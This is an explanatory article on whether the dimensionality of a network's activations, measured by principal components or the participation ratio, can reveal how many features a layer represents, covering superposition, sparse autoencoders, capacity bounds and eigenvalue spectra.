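# Can the dimensionality of a network's activations reveal how many features it represents?

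## What is being measured, and what is being counted?

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, want to know which properties of the input these numbers represent, such as whether a sentence is in French or a photograph shows a floppy ear. They call these properties features. They also want to know how many features a layer represents, which is hard to determine because training doesn't produce a list of them.

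Neuroscientists often describe the measured activity of large groups of brain cells by its dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. The same calculation works on an artificial network. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, write that dimensionality reflects the number of independent variables that the activity encodes, which is the idea behind using it to count features. But there are several kinds of dimensionality, and none equals the number of features except under particular conditions.

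### Activity as a cloud of points

In a layer with three neurons, one input might produce the activations 2, 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Ten thousand inputs give a cloud of ten thousand points. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe brain recordings in the same way and call the space a state space; for artificial networks, it is usually called activation space. A layer with m neurons has an activation space with m axes. We can't picture the space when m is greater than three, but the arithmetic is the same.

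The covariance matrix is an m-by-m table that describes the shape of the cloud. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and every other entry holds the covariance of two neurons, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and zero if they have no linear relation. Suppose that in the three-neuron layer every neuron has variance 2 and every pair has covariance 1.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on for each remaining dimension. These directions, called the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it. In the example, the first component is the direction (1, 1, 1), in which all three neurons move together, and its eigenvalue is 4. The other two components have eigenvalue 1 each.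 The eigenvalues add up to 6, the same as the three original variances of 2, because the analysis redistributes the variance without changing the total. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the principal-component spectrum.

Strictly, the number of dimensions this cloud has is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which here is three. That count is nearly useless for real data, because a little noise on every neuron makes every eigenvalue non-zero and the count equals m. So researchers use counts that discount the small eigenvalues.

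One measure of dimensionality is the number of components needed to reach a stated share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold. In the example, the first component accounts for 4/6 of the variance, or 67%, and the first two account for 83%, so the count is two. It would be one with a 60% threshold and three with a 90% threshold.

The participation ratio does away with the threshold. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, λₘ, it is

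PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₘ²).

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The ratio is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and m when it spreads evenly over all m directions. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* treats it as roughly the number of dimensions that explain 80% of the variance. The two counts agree in this example, but they can differ. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the participation ratio is just under 4, while reaching 80% of the variance takes 61 components. Squaring gives large eigenvalues more weight, so a long tail of small ones adds little to the ratio, which is a problem if the rare features are in that tail.

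In a large population the ratio can also be far smaller than the number of neurons, because it grows more slowly than the population. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, write it in terms of the entries of the covariance matrix. When all m neurons have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation r, their formula reduces to m / (1 + (m − 1)r²). Three neurons with a correlation of ½ again give 2. A thousand neurons with a correlation of only 0.1 give about 91, and at that correlation the ratio stays below 100 however many neurons are added. Many weak correlations can therefore keep the ratio low, which is how Dahmen and colleagues explain the low dimensionality of their recordings from mouse visual cortex.

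Both counts estimate the embedding dimensionality, which is the number of linear dimensions needed to contain the activity. "Dimensionality" can refer to three other quantities. The ambient dimensionality is the number of axes of the whole space, m, and does not depend on the activity. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the activity lies. The local dimensionality is the number of directions in which activations vary within a small neighbourhood, or within one cluster of inputs.

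The dimensionality of a ring depends on which definition is used. Its intrinsic dimensionality is one, because a single angle specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimensionality, the number of linear dimensions needed to contain it, is two if the ring is flat and three or more if it is warped. Its local dimensionality is one everywhere, because any short enough arc is close to a straight line. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings of cells in the mouse thalamus that track head direction. The activity lay on a ring, and position on the ring matched head direction, but the ring had so many twists that its embedding dimensionality was much larger than one. Counting its principal components would therefore overstate the number of variables it encodes. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimensionality reflects which variables the activity encodes, while embedding dimensionality reflects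 how the circuit processes them.

### Features as directions

Features are harder to define than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" all qualify and the list never ends. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes whatever a network has discovered that people have not. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that this is slightly circular. The lack of an agreed definition is part of why features are hard to count.

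The mathematics can go ahead without one, provided that each feature has a value on each input and a direction in activation space. This is the linear feature model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take as the starting point of their survey. Let there be n features with values f₁ to fₙ on a given input. Feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers, one for each neuron. The activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

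h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, or in short h = Wf,

where the matrix W has the n directions as its columns. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear, and for a trained network even that is a hypothesis, which may hold for some features and fail for others.

A feature's direction need not align with a single neuron. In the three-neuron layer, suppose "the text is in French" has the direction (1, 1, 0) and "the text mentions a dog" has the direction (1, −1, 0). A French text about a dog then produces (2, 0, 0). The first neuron responds to both features, so interpretability researchers call it polysemantic. Because the two directions are at right angles, projecting the activations onto each one still recovers that feature's value with no contribution from the other.

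The dimensionality of the activations equals the number of features, n, if the features vary independently and their directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The directions can only be perpendicular if n is no larger than m, the number of dimensions in the activation space. Each feature direction is then an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that feature. All other eigenvalues are zero, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues is n.

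Classical factor models make a similar assumption. They split each neuron's activity into a part shared with the population, which is driven by a few latent variables, and noise private to that neuron. The shared part has as many dimensions as there are latent variables, so long as those variables vary independently and no variable's pattern across the neurons is a combination of the others'. In practice, researchers do use the number of dimensions to choose the number of latent variables. For example, *Investigation of Neural Substrates of Erroneous Behavior in a Delayed-Response Task* uses two factors to analyze recordings from mice because an earlier study of the same data had found that two dimensions represented the activity well.

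Common measures of dimensionality can undercount features even when the features are independent and lie on perpendicular directions. Suppose three such features have variances of 4, 1 and 1, which are then also the eigenvalues. Counting the non-zero eigenvalues correctly gives three, but the 80% rule and the participation ratio both give two. The participation ratio equals the number of features only if they all have the same variance, and a rarely active feature usually has a small variance. Principal component analysis also cannot identify all three features, because two of them share an eigenvalue and any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane would serve equally well as principal components.

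### More features than dimensions

All of this assumed that n is at most m. The covariance matrix of m neurons has m eigenvalues, so if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, counting principal components will always underestimate the number of features.

Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Their explanation of how this can work depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features, k out of n, are active on any one input. A language model may have features for thousands of people, places and grammatical constructions, but a given sentence involves only a handful of them. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains informally that a network can represent only one feature per neuron when combinations of features are common, but that superposition becomes possible when combinations of many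 features are rare.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1. The first raises the single activation by one and the second lowers it by one, so h = f₁ − f₂. An activation of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one input in ten thousand. So one dimension represents two features almost without error, and the principal-component count is one.

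The cancellation is an instance of interference, which superposition makes unavoidable. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so when there are more than m, some overlap, and the readout of one feature includes a little of other active features. A linear readout cannot filter this out well enough. In the two-feature case, the best one explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does much better. Superposition is easier in high-dimensional spaces because they have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions.

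Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition without its being designed in. They trained a small network to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Principal component analysis of the hidden layer would find two dimensions in all three cases. Elhage and colleagues were careful about how much should generalise from these toy models, with their made-up features, to real networks, but a toy model is enough to show that dimensionality does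 not always equal the number of features.

### Looking for the directions instead

If there are more features than dimensions, finding them requires a method that can return more than m directions. Principal component analysis, factor analysis and conventional independent component analysis cannot do this. Elhage and colleagues pointed to sparse coding, an older family of methods that looks for directions such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. Most current work uses a version called a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a large one.

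It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Uh + b), where the matrix U and the offsets b come from training. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as ĥ = Dz + c, so that each latent contributes its own column of D, scaled by how active it is, on top of a constant vector c. In the original design, training minimises

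‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Without a penalty like this, the extra latents would not help, because any m independent directions can already reconstruct every vector in an m-dimensional space, and nothing would favour the network's own feature directions over others. The penalty is meant to make the columns of D match the feature directions wᵢ.

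Because this is only a hope, Shi and colleagues use the neutral word "latent" for these units, each of which is a candidate feature. As they stress, the experimenter sets the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder, called the dictionary width, before training starts, for example at 16,000. The dictionary width is a different quantity from the unknown n.

The toy-model paper ends with open questions, including "Is there a statistical test for catching superposition?" and how many features a network should be expected to store in superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought that compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, should give upper bounds on that number, and they hoped for tighter ones. They cared about the answer partly for safety reasons. Someone who could list every feature of a network would be much closer to showing that it will never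 deliberately deceive people, but the list is of limited use for that purpose if nobody can tell how long it should be. Four years later, Shi and colleagues still describe the features of a trained network as usually unknown.

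## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

The code h = f₁ − f₂ puts two features into one dimension and is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Shi and colleagues score a readout by its R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

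The ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It errs only when both features are present, by 1 on each. That happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The score is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

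A linear readout can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, and its best possible score is the squared correlation between h and the feature. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, so that score is at most 1/2. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. With p at 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is present and −0.49 when only the second is, although the correct values are 1 and 0. Making the features rarer doesn't improve the score, because both errors become less frequent but the feature's variance shrinks in the same proportion. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear readout need not mean that the feature is absent from the activations.

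Instead of sharing the dimension, the layer could give all of it to f₁ and always output 0 for f₂. The average total squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for the shared code with a ReLU. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

In one dimension, two features can only point in the same direction or in opposite directions. With more dimensions, their directions can overlap much less. The overlap of two unit-length directions is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

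Choosing directions at random is enough to find many with small overlaps. One way is to toss a coin to set each of a direction's m entries to +1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap of two such directions is an average of m random signs, typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.03 when m is 1,000. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on such averages, which states that the probability of an overlap exceeding μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that a set of roughly exp(mμ²/4) directions can have no overlap larger than μ.

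For overlaps of at most 0.2 (angles of at least 78 degrees), the formula guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000, because doubling m squares the number. For overlaps of at most 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, it guarantees only 12, which is well below the true maximum, since 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions are available. The exponential growth only becomes useful once mμ² is fairly large. A theorem by Alon, which Garg and colleagues also use, shows that at a fixed small overlap, the maximum number of directions cannot grow faster than exponentially with m.

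Although each overlap can be small, the total cannot be. For n unit directions in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the squared overlaps satisfy

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The proof that Shi and colleagues give starts from the n-by-n table of dot products, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the entries, and this sum is smallest, at n²/m, when m eigenvalues share the total equally. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the bound. Five directions in a regular pentagon meet it exactly, with a total of 7.5.

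In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the total squared overlap between features is at least 90,000. That is an average of 9 per feature, or a typical overlap of 0.03 with each of the others. If ten other features are active with value 1, and positive and negative overlaps are about equally common, they interfere with the readout of an eleventh by about 0.03 × √10, or 0.095, which is small next to a signal of 1. With the same overlaps, if all 10,000 features varied independently on every input, the interference would typically be three times as large as the feature's own signal.

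### Reading the features back

Some combinations of features produce the same activations, so no readout can tell them apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that three features share two dimensions. A dark red, with a red value of 1/3 and no green or blue, then lands on the same point as a salmon with red, green and blue values of 1, 2/3 and 2/3. If at most two of the three colours can be active at once, salmon is ruled out and every point has exactly one interpretation.

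Shi and colleagues show that when n uncorrelated features have equal variance, any linear readout from m dimensions leaves a total squared error of at least n − m times that variance. The average R² is therefore at most m/n, which is 1/2 for the two-feature code and only 10% for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

R² makes this interference look worse than it is, because it is a harsh measure for rare features. With ten of the 10,000 features active at a time, each has a variance of only about 0.001, while interference of 0.095 has a mean square of 0.009, about nine times as large. But a threshold of 0.5 is more than five times the typical interference, so using it would almost always correctly detect whether a feature is present.

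Garg and colleagues use a criterion closer to this. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, at most k are non-zero, and the readout must come within ε of every feature's value on every such input. The required width of the layer then depends on the kind of readout.

If the decoder can perform any calculation, classical results in compressed sensing apply. The decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed h. For suitable feature directions, including random ones, this exactly recovers every list with at most k active features, using a width of order k log(n/k). That width is of the same order as the number of bits needed to specify which k of n features are active, which is about k log₂(n/k). For 10 active features out of 10,000, the exact figure is 111 bits.

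A single linear map, with the same weights for every input, needs far more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log n is enough. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features together cause less than ε of interference. The number of available directions depends on mμ², where m is the width and μ is the largest permitted overlap. Since μ shrinks in proportion to 1/k, m has to grow in proportion to k².

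They also prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). This is harder to show, because the readout for a feature need not use the feature's own direction, so large overlaps between features aren't necessarily harmful. They show that if the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the readout of the other. Counting these pairs shows that at least 2k features must interfere noticeably with some readout. At least k of them push it in the same direction, so an input that activates those k pushes the readout's error above the permitted limit.

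The worst case may be rare, though. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, requires a linear readout to work only with high probability when the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance. A width of order k log n is then enough, because interference from different features mostly cancels. The table gives the three rates with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1.

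| Readout and guarantee | Rate | k = 10, n = 10,000 | k = 10, n = 1,000,000 | k = 20, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation, every input | k ln(n/k) | 69 | 115 | 216 |
| One linear map, every input | k² ln n | 921 | 1,382 | 5,526 |
| One linear map, high probability | k ln n | 92 | 138 | 276 |

A hundred times more features costs little in any row, while doubling the number active at once quadruples the width in the second.

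The rates omit constant factors, so these numbers can't be read as widths for a real layer. The constant can be worked out for the construction by Garg and colleagues, where a width of about 4k² ln(n)/ε² is sufficient. With ten features active and a tolerance of 1/2, that is 14,700 dimensions for 10,000 features, more than giving each feature its own dimension would take. For a million features it is 22,100, far fewer than one per feature. Vompa's corresponding formula gives about 1,160 dimensions for the 10,000 features, if there is no other noise and a 1% chance of failure is acceptable.

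Ivanitskiy and colleagues give explicit bounds for a ReLU readout that only has to identify which features are active. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, they show that the largest number of active features it can always identify is between 1 and 107, so the bounds give only a rough estimate of capacity. They find the same gap between typical and worst cases as Vompa. With n features in m dimensions, the readout can handle almost all sets of active features up to a size of order m/log n, but all sets only up to order √m. For a very regular arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees that the readout can identify any three active features, but in their illustration it correctly identifies a set of six.

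Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear map leaves the worst-case k² rate for binary features unchanged. If the ReLU's output separates "present" from "absent", so does a threshold on the linear readout before it. In the one-dimensional, two-feature code, the ReLU reduced the average error by discarding negative estimates, which a threshold at 1/2 would also have done.

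### Each feature's share of the dimensions

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues suggest another way to describe the crowding, which is to ask what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is the feature's direction rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all n features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the two-feature code, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Features in a triangle get 2/3 each, and those in a pentagon get 2/5.

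When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at such fractions instead of varying smoothly. Some arrangements combined two shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For instance, three features might form a triangle in a plane while two more point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. Each of the triangle's features then gets 2/3 of a dimension and each of the other two gets 1/2, which adds up to three dimensions.

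Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity a feature's capacity. They prove that the total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions, or more precisely the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions that the feature directions span.

So the sum gives the number of dimensions, not the number of features. The dimensionalities of five features in a pentagon add up to 2, as do those of two perpendicular features. The measure also requires every feature's true direction, because the sum in the denominator includes all of them. Someone who knew only two neighbouring directions of the pentagon would calculate a dimensionality of 0.91 for each instead of 0.4. In a toy model, the directions can be read from the weight matrix, but in a trained network someone would first have to find them all, and could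 then count the features without using the measure.

### What could be stored and what is

The width m therefore limits the number of linear dimensions but puts no practical limit on n. With unlimited precision, even one neuron could represent any number of features. The code h = f₁/2 + f₂/4 + f₃/8 + … is linear in its features, and if they are all 0 or 1, the binary digits of h list them all. Any noise breaks this code. If h has only 16 distinguishable levels, it can hold four binary features that vary freely. A thousand neurons with 16 levels each could carry up to 4,000 bits, far more than the 111 bits needed to specify which ten of 10,000 features are active, but a decoder that used all of that capacity might look nothing like a layer of a neural network.

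Any figure for a layer's capacity thus assumes a decoder, a level of sparsity and a tolerated error. It also depends on how the network uses the features. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, and one of them concerns computing new features rather than storing existing ones. For certain families of logical functions, the number of outputs a network can compute grows no faster than m²/log m, though a layer could store exponentially many such outputs.

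A network may also store fewer features than its capacity allows. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to allocate dimensions in a toy model with squared activations, where features differ in importance, meaning their weight in the correct output. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share. How many share depends on the features' kurtosis, which measures how much of their variance comes from rare, large values and tends to be high for sparse features. At a kurtosis of 3 or below, none share, and the m most important features take all m dimensions. At a kurtosis of 11, features share if their importance is between 20% and 100% of the level needed for a whole dimension.

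Networks trained on artificial data can differ widely in how many features they store per dimension. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to compress 32 features of steadily declining importance into 8 dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time. The network kept 22 features, fewer than three per dimension, and dropped the 10 least important. With 160 equally important features, each absent 99% of the time, a network with 20 dimensions kept a sizeable direction for every feature, or eight per dimension.

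## What does the principal-component spectrum show when sparse features are superposed?

Principal component analysis of Bal's second network can return at most 20 components, whether the network represents 160 features or 1,600. However, we can use the linear feature model h = Wf to work out how the sizes of the eigenvalues depend on n.

Suppose that the features vary independently and that feature i has variance sᵢ. The activation of neuron a is the sum of all the feature values, each multiplied by that feature's entry for the neuron, W(a, i). The covariance of neurons a and b therefore has one term for every pair of features. Independent features have zero covariance, so only the terms that pair a feature with itself remain:

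C(a, b) = Σᵢ sᵢ W(a, i) W(b, i).

For the whole matrix, this is

C = WSWᵀ = s₁w₁w₁ᵀ + s₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + sₙwₙwₙᵀ,

where S has the feature variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

Each term adds variance along a single direction, wᵢ. The rank of C (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) rises by one with each feature whose direction lies outside the span of the earlier directions. Once the directions span all m dimensions, the rank stays at m, and further features can only change the sizes of the eigenvalues.

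Sparsity affects C only through the variances. A feature that is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has a variance of 1, and one that is 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a variance of 0.99. Replacing one with the other hardly changes the spectrum, although only the rare feature can share dimensions with little interference. Higher-order statistics such as kurtosis differ between the two, but principal component analysis doesn't use them.

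### Polygons

The eigenvalues are easy to calculate when the feature directions form a regular polygon, like the pentagon in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. For example, take the unit-length directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which form a triangle. If each feature has variance 1, the diagonal entries of C are 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2 and 0 + ¾ + ¾ = 3/2, and the off-diagonal entry is 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0. So both eigenvalues are 3/2.

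The same sums for n evenly spaced directions give two eigenvalues of n/2 whenever n is at least three. Both eigenvalues are 5/2 for a pentagon and 3 for a hexagon, for example. Because the two are always equal, the participation ratio is exactly 2 for every such polygon.

The eigenvalues grow with both the number of features and their variances. For example, three features with variance 5/3 in a triangle have the same covariance matrix as five features with variance 1 in a pentagon. For any arrangement of unit-length directions, the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the feature variances, so this total gives the number of features only if the average variance of a feature is already known.

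Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, analyze three features arranged in a triangle and two that point in opposite directions, perpendicular to the triangle. The two groups together fill three dimensions. The matrix WWᵀ, which equals C when every variance is 1, has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 2. Each eigenvalue is the number of features in a group divided by the number of dimensions they share. Ivanov and colleagues prove that features form groups like these whenever their fractional dimensionalities add up to m. The sum was very close to m in the 3,200 toy networks they trained, each with 1,024 features. Like the dimensionality measure, their method requires W.

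### Random directions

Random directions leave a slight trace of n in the spectrum, because they don't fill the space quite evenly. The participation ratio is convenient for measuring this, since it can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of C (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the sum of their squares is the trace of C². For unit-length directions,

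tr C = Σᵢ sᵢ and tr C² = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢsⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

When i and j are the same feature, the overlap is 1. When they differ, the squared overlap averages 1/m, in line with the typical overlap of 1/√m between random directions. The expected trace of C² is therefore

Σᵢ sᵢ² + (1/m)[(Σᵢ sᵢ)² − Σᵢ sᵢ²].

Let N be the participation ratio of the feature variances, (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / Σᵢ sᵢ². It equals n if all the variances are equal and is smaller if they are not. Dividing the expected trace of C² by (tr C)² gives

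1/PR ≈ 1/m + (1 − 1/m)/N.

This is an approximation because the trace for any particular set of random directions differs slightly from the average. The typical relative error is at most about 2/(m + N), which is 0.2% for m = 100 and N = 1,000.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found a relation of the same form for the dimensionality of a sample of neurons in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, and compared it to electrical resistors in parallel. The smaller of the two quantities largely determines the result. When N is much larger than m, the participation ratio is close to m, whatever the exact value of N.

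The table gives worked examples for a layer with 100 dimensions. In one case all features have the same variance, and in the other feature i has variance 1/i.

| Features, n | PR, equal variances | N, variances 1/i | PR, variances 1/i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 16 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 34 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 58 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 126 | 56 |

With equal variances, increasing the number of features from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the participation ratio by only eight. A hundred perpendicular features with equal variances would have a participation ratio of exactly 100, which is higher than that of 10,000 features in random directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the participation ratio counts significant dimensions and does not directly measure how many features share each neuron.

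### Working backwards to the number of features

The formula can nevertheless be solved for N:

N = (m − 1)PR / (m − PR).

For features of equal variance, N equals n, so N works reasonably well as a count of features when there is little superposition. In the example with m = 100, a participation ratio of 50.25 gives 100 features, and an error of 0.5 in the ratio changes the count only to 98 or 102.

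When PR is close to m, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in PR change the estimate of N greatly. In 100 dimensions, a participation ratio of 99 gives 9,801 features, but 98.5 gives 6,501 and 99.5 gives 19,701. In general, a small percentage error in the participation ratio is multiplied by about 1 + N/m in the estimate of N. With 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, a 1% error in the participation ratio makes the count meaningless.

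Measuring activations on too few inputs can easily cause an error of this size. Chun and colleagues show that using P inputs adds about 1/P to 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. In the example with 10,000 features, using 10,000 inputs lowers the participation ratio from 99.0 to 98.0, and the formula returns about 5,000 features. Using more inputs would raise the estimate even though the network had not changed.

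Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes how noise of roughly equal size in every direction pulls the participation ratio towards the number of dimensions. If the noise's total variance is a fraction a of the features' total variance, the formula overestimates N by a factor of (1 + a)², so 10% noise makes 10,000 features look like 12,100. In that paper, the variance responsible for the bias differed by a factor of 700 between networks trained from different random seeds, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. Calculating the participation ratio from two separate halves of the data can remove this bias, and Chun and colleagues provide estimators that correct for both noise and limited sampling.

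But better estimators can't correct for a wrong assumption about the directions. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives the lower bound on the average squared overlap per pair as (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), slightly below the 1/m expected for random directions. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.0090 and the random value is 0.0100. If a network reached the bound and its features had equal variances, its participation ratio would be exactly 100, for which the formula gives infinitely many features. The estimate therefore depends on a 10% difference in the average squared overlap, and training may well reduce overlaps below the random level because interference increases the error.

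Unequal variances make the number of features harder to recover, because the formula returns N instead of n. In the table, when the variances fall as 1/i, going from 1,000 features to a million only raises the participation ratio from 26 to 56. Someone who knew that the variances fell exactly as 1/i could still calculate n from N, but the answer is extremely sensitive to the exponent. If the variances fall as 1/i^1.1 instead, the participation ratio is 23 for 10,000 features, lower than the table's 26 for 1,000, and 31 for a million. If they fall as 1/i², N never exceeds 2.5, however many features there are.

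A count based on the spectrum can at best cover the features that the network kept. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on features whose probability of being active fell as a power law. When the hidden layer was too narrow for all of them, the rarer features were more likely to end up with directions of almost zero length, and such features contribute almost nothing to C. For directions that aren't of unit length, the variance sᵢ in the formulas becomes sᵢ‖wᵢ‖², so a feature can have little weight in the spectrum either because it rarely varies or because its direction is short.

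### Flat spectra, power laws and elbows

The participation ratio reduces the spectrum to one number, so perhaps the shape of the whole spectrum is more informative. For many random directions with equal variances, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Relative to their average, they lie between

(1 − √(m/n))² and (1 + √(m/n))².

The spectrum becomes flatter as the number of features grows. With 100 dimensions, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4 for 100 features, from 0.47 to 1.73 for 1,000, and from 0.81 to 1.21 for 10,000.

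This distribution is better known for describing noise. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the covariance matrix of a finite number of data points whose coordinates vary independently with equal variance. The number of data points replaces the number of features, so a thousand samples of pure noise from 100 neurons have the same theoretical spectrum as perfectly measured activations with 1,000 features in random directions. Estimating from the width of the spectrum gives 1,000 in both cases, but for the noise this is the number of samples.

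A flat spectrum means only that variance is spread evenly over the dimensions. The layer could contain m perpendicular features of equal variance, more than m in a regular arrangement, very many in random directions, or mostly noise.

When a layer's spectrum follows a power law, with the jth eigenvalue falling roughly as j^−α, its slope indicates how quickly the feature variances fall, provided the features are independent and their directions are close to random. This inference rests on a proof in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) that if the variances of the original variables fall with an exponent above 1, a random linear projection into fewer dimensions very probably keeps the same rate of decay, up to constant factors. For Gaussian data, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) showed in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that adding a polynomial nonlinearity at each neuron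 also preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction.

The slope doesn't reveal how many features there are. If the i-th feature has variance 1/i², all the features after the 10,000th have a combined variance of about 0.0001, out of a total of 1.64, even if there are infinitely many.

With an exponent of 1, the rare features matter more. In a layer with 100 dimensions and 10,000 features, the features after the hundredth have a combined variance of 4.6. Spread over 100 dimensions, this adds about 0.046 to each eigenvalue, which is more than the hundredth feature's variance of 0.01. The far end of the spectrum flattens out at roughly this level. With a million features, the level would be about 0.092, so it depends on the number of features, but noise spread evenly over the dimensions would also raise it.

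*Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) also finds that an exponent of 1 separates two regimes, and that the ratio of latent features to measured variables matters too. The paper proposes its model as a null model, a baseline for data whose only structure is a power-law hierarchy of variances. A measured spectrum that fits this baseline is therefore not evidence of any other structure.

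An elbow is a sharp drop between a few large eigenvalues and a long run of similar, smaller ones. Counting only the eigenvalues before the drop as features makes sense if the rest are noise, and Cocco and colleagues suggest the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution as a guide to how many components to keep.

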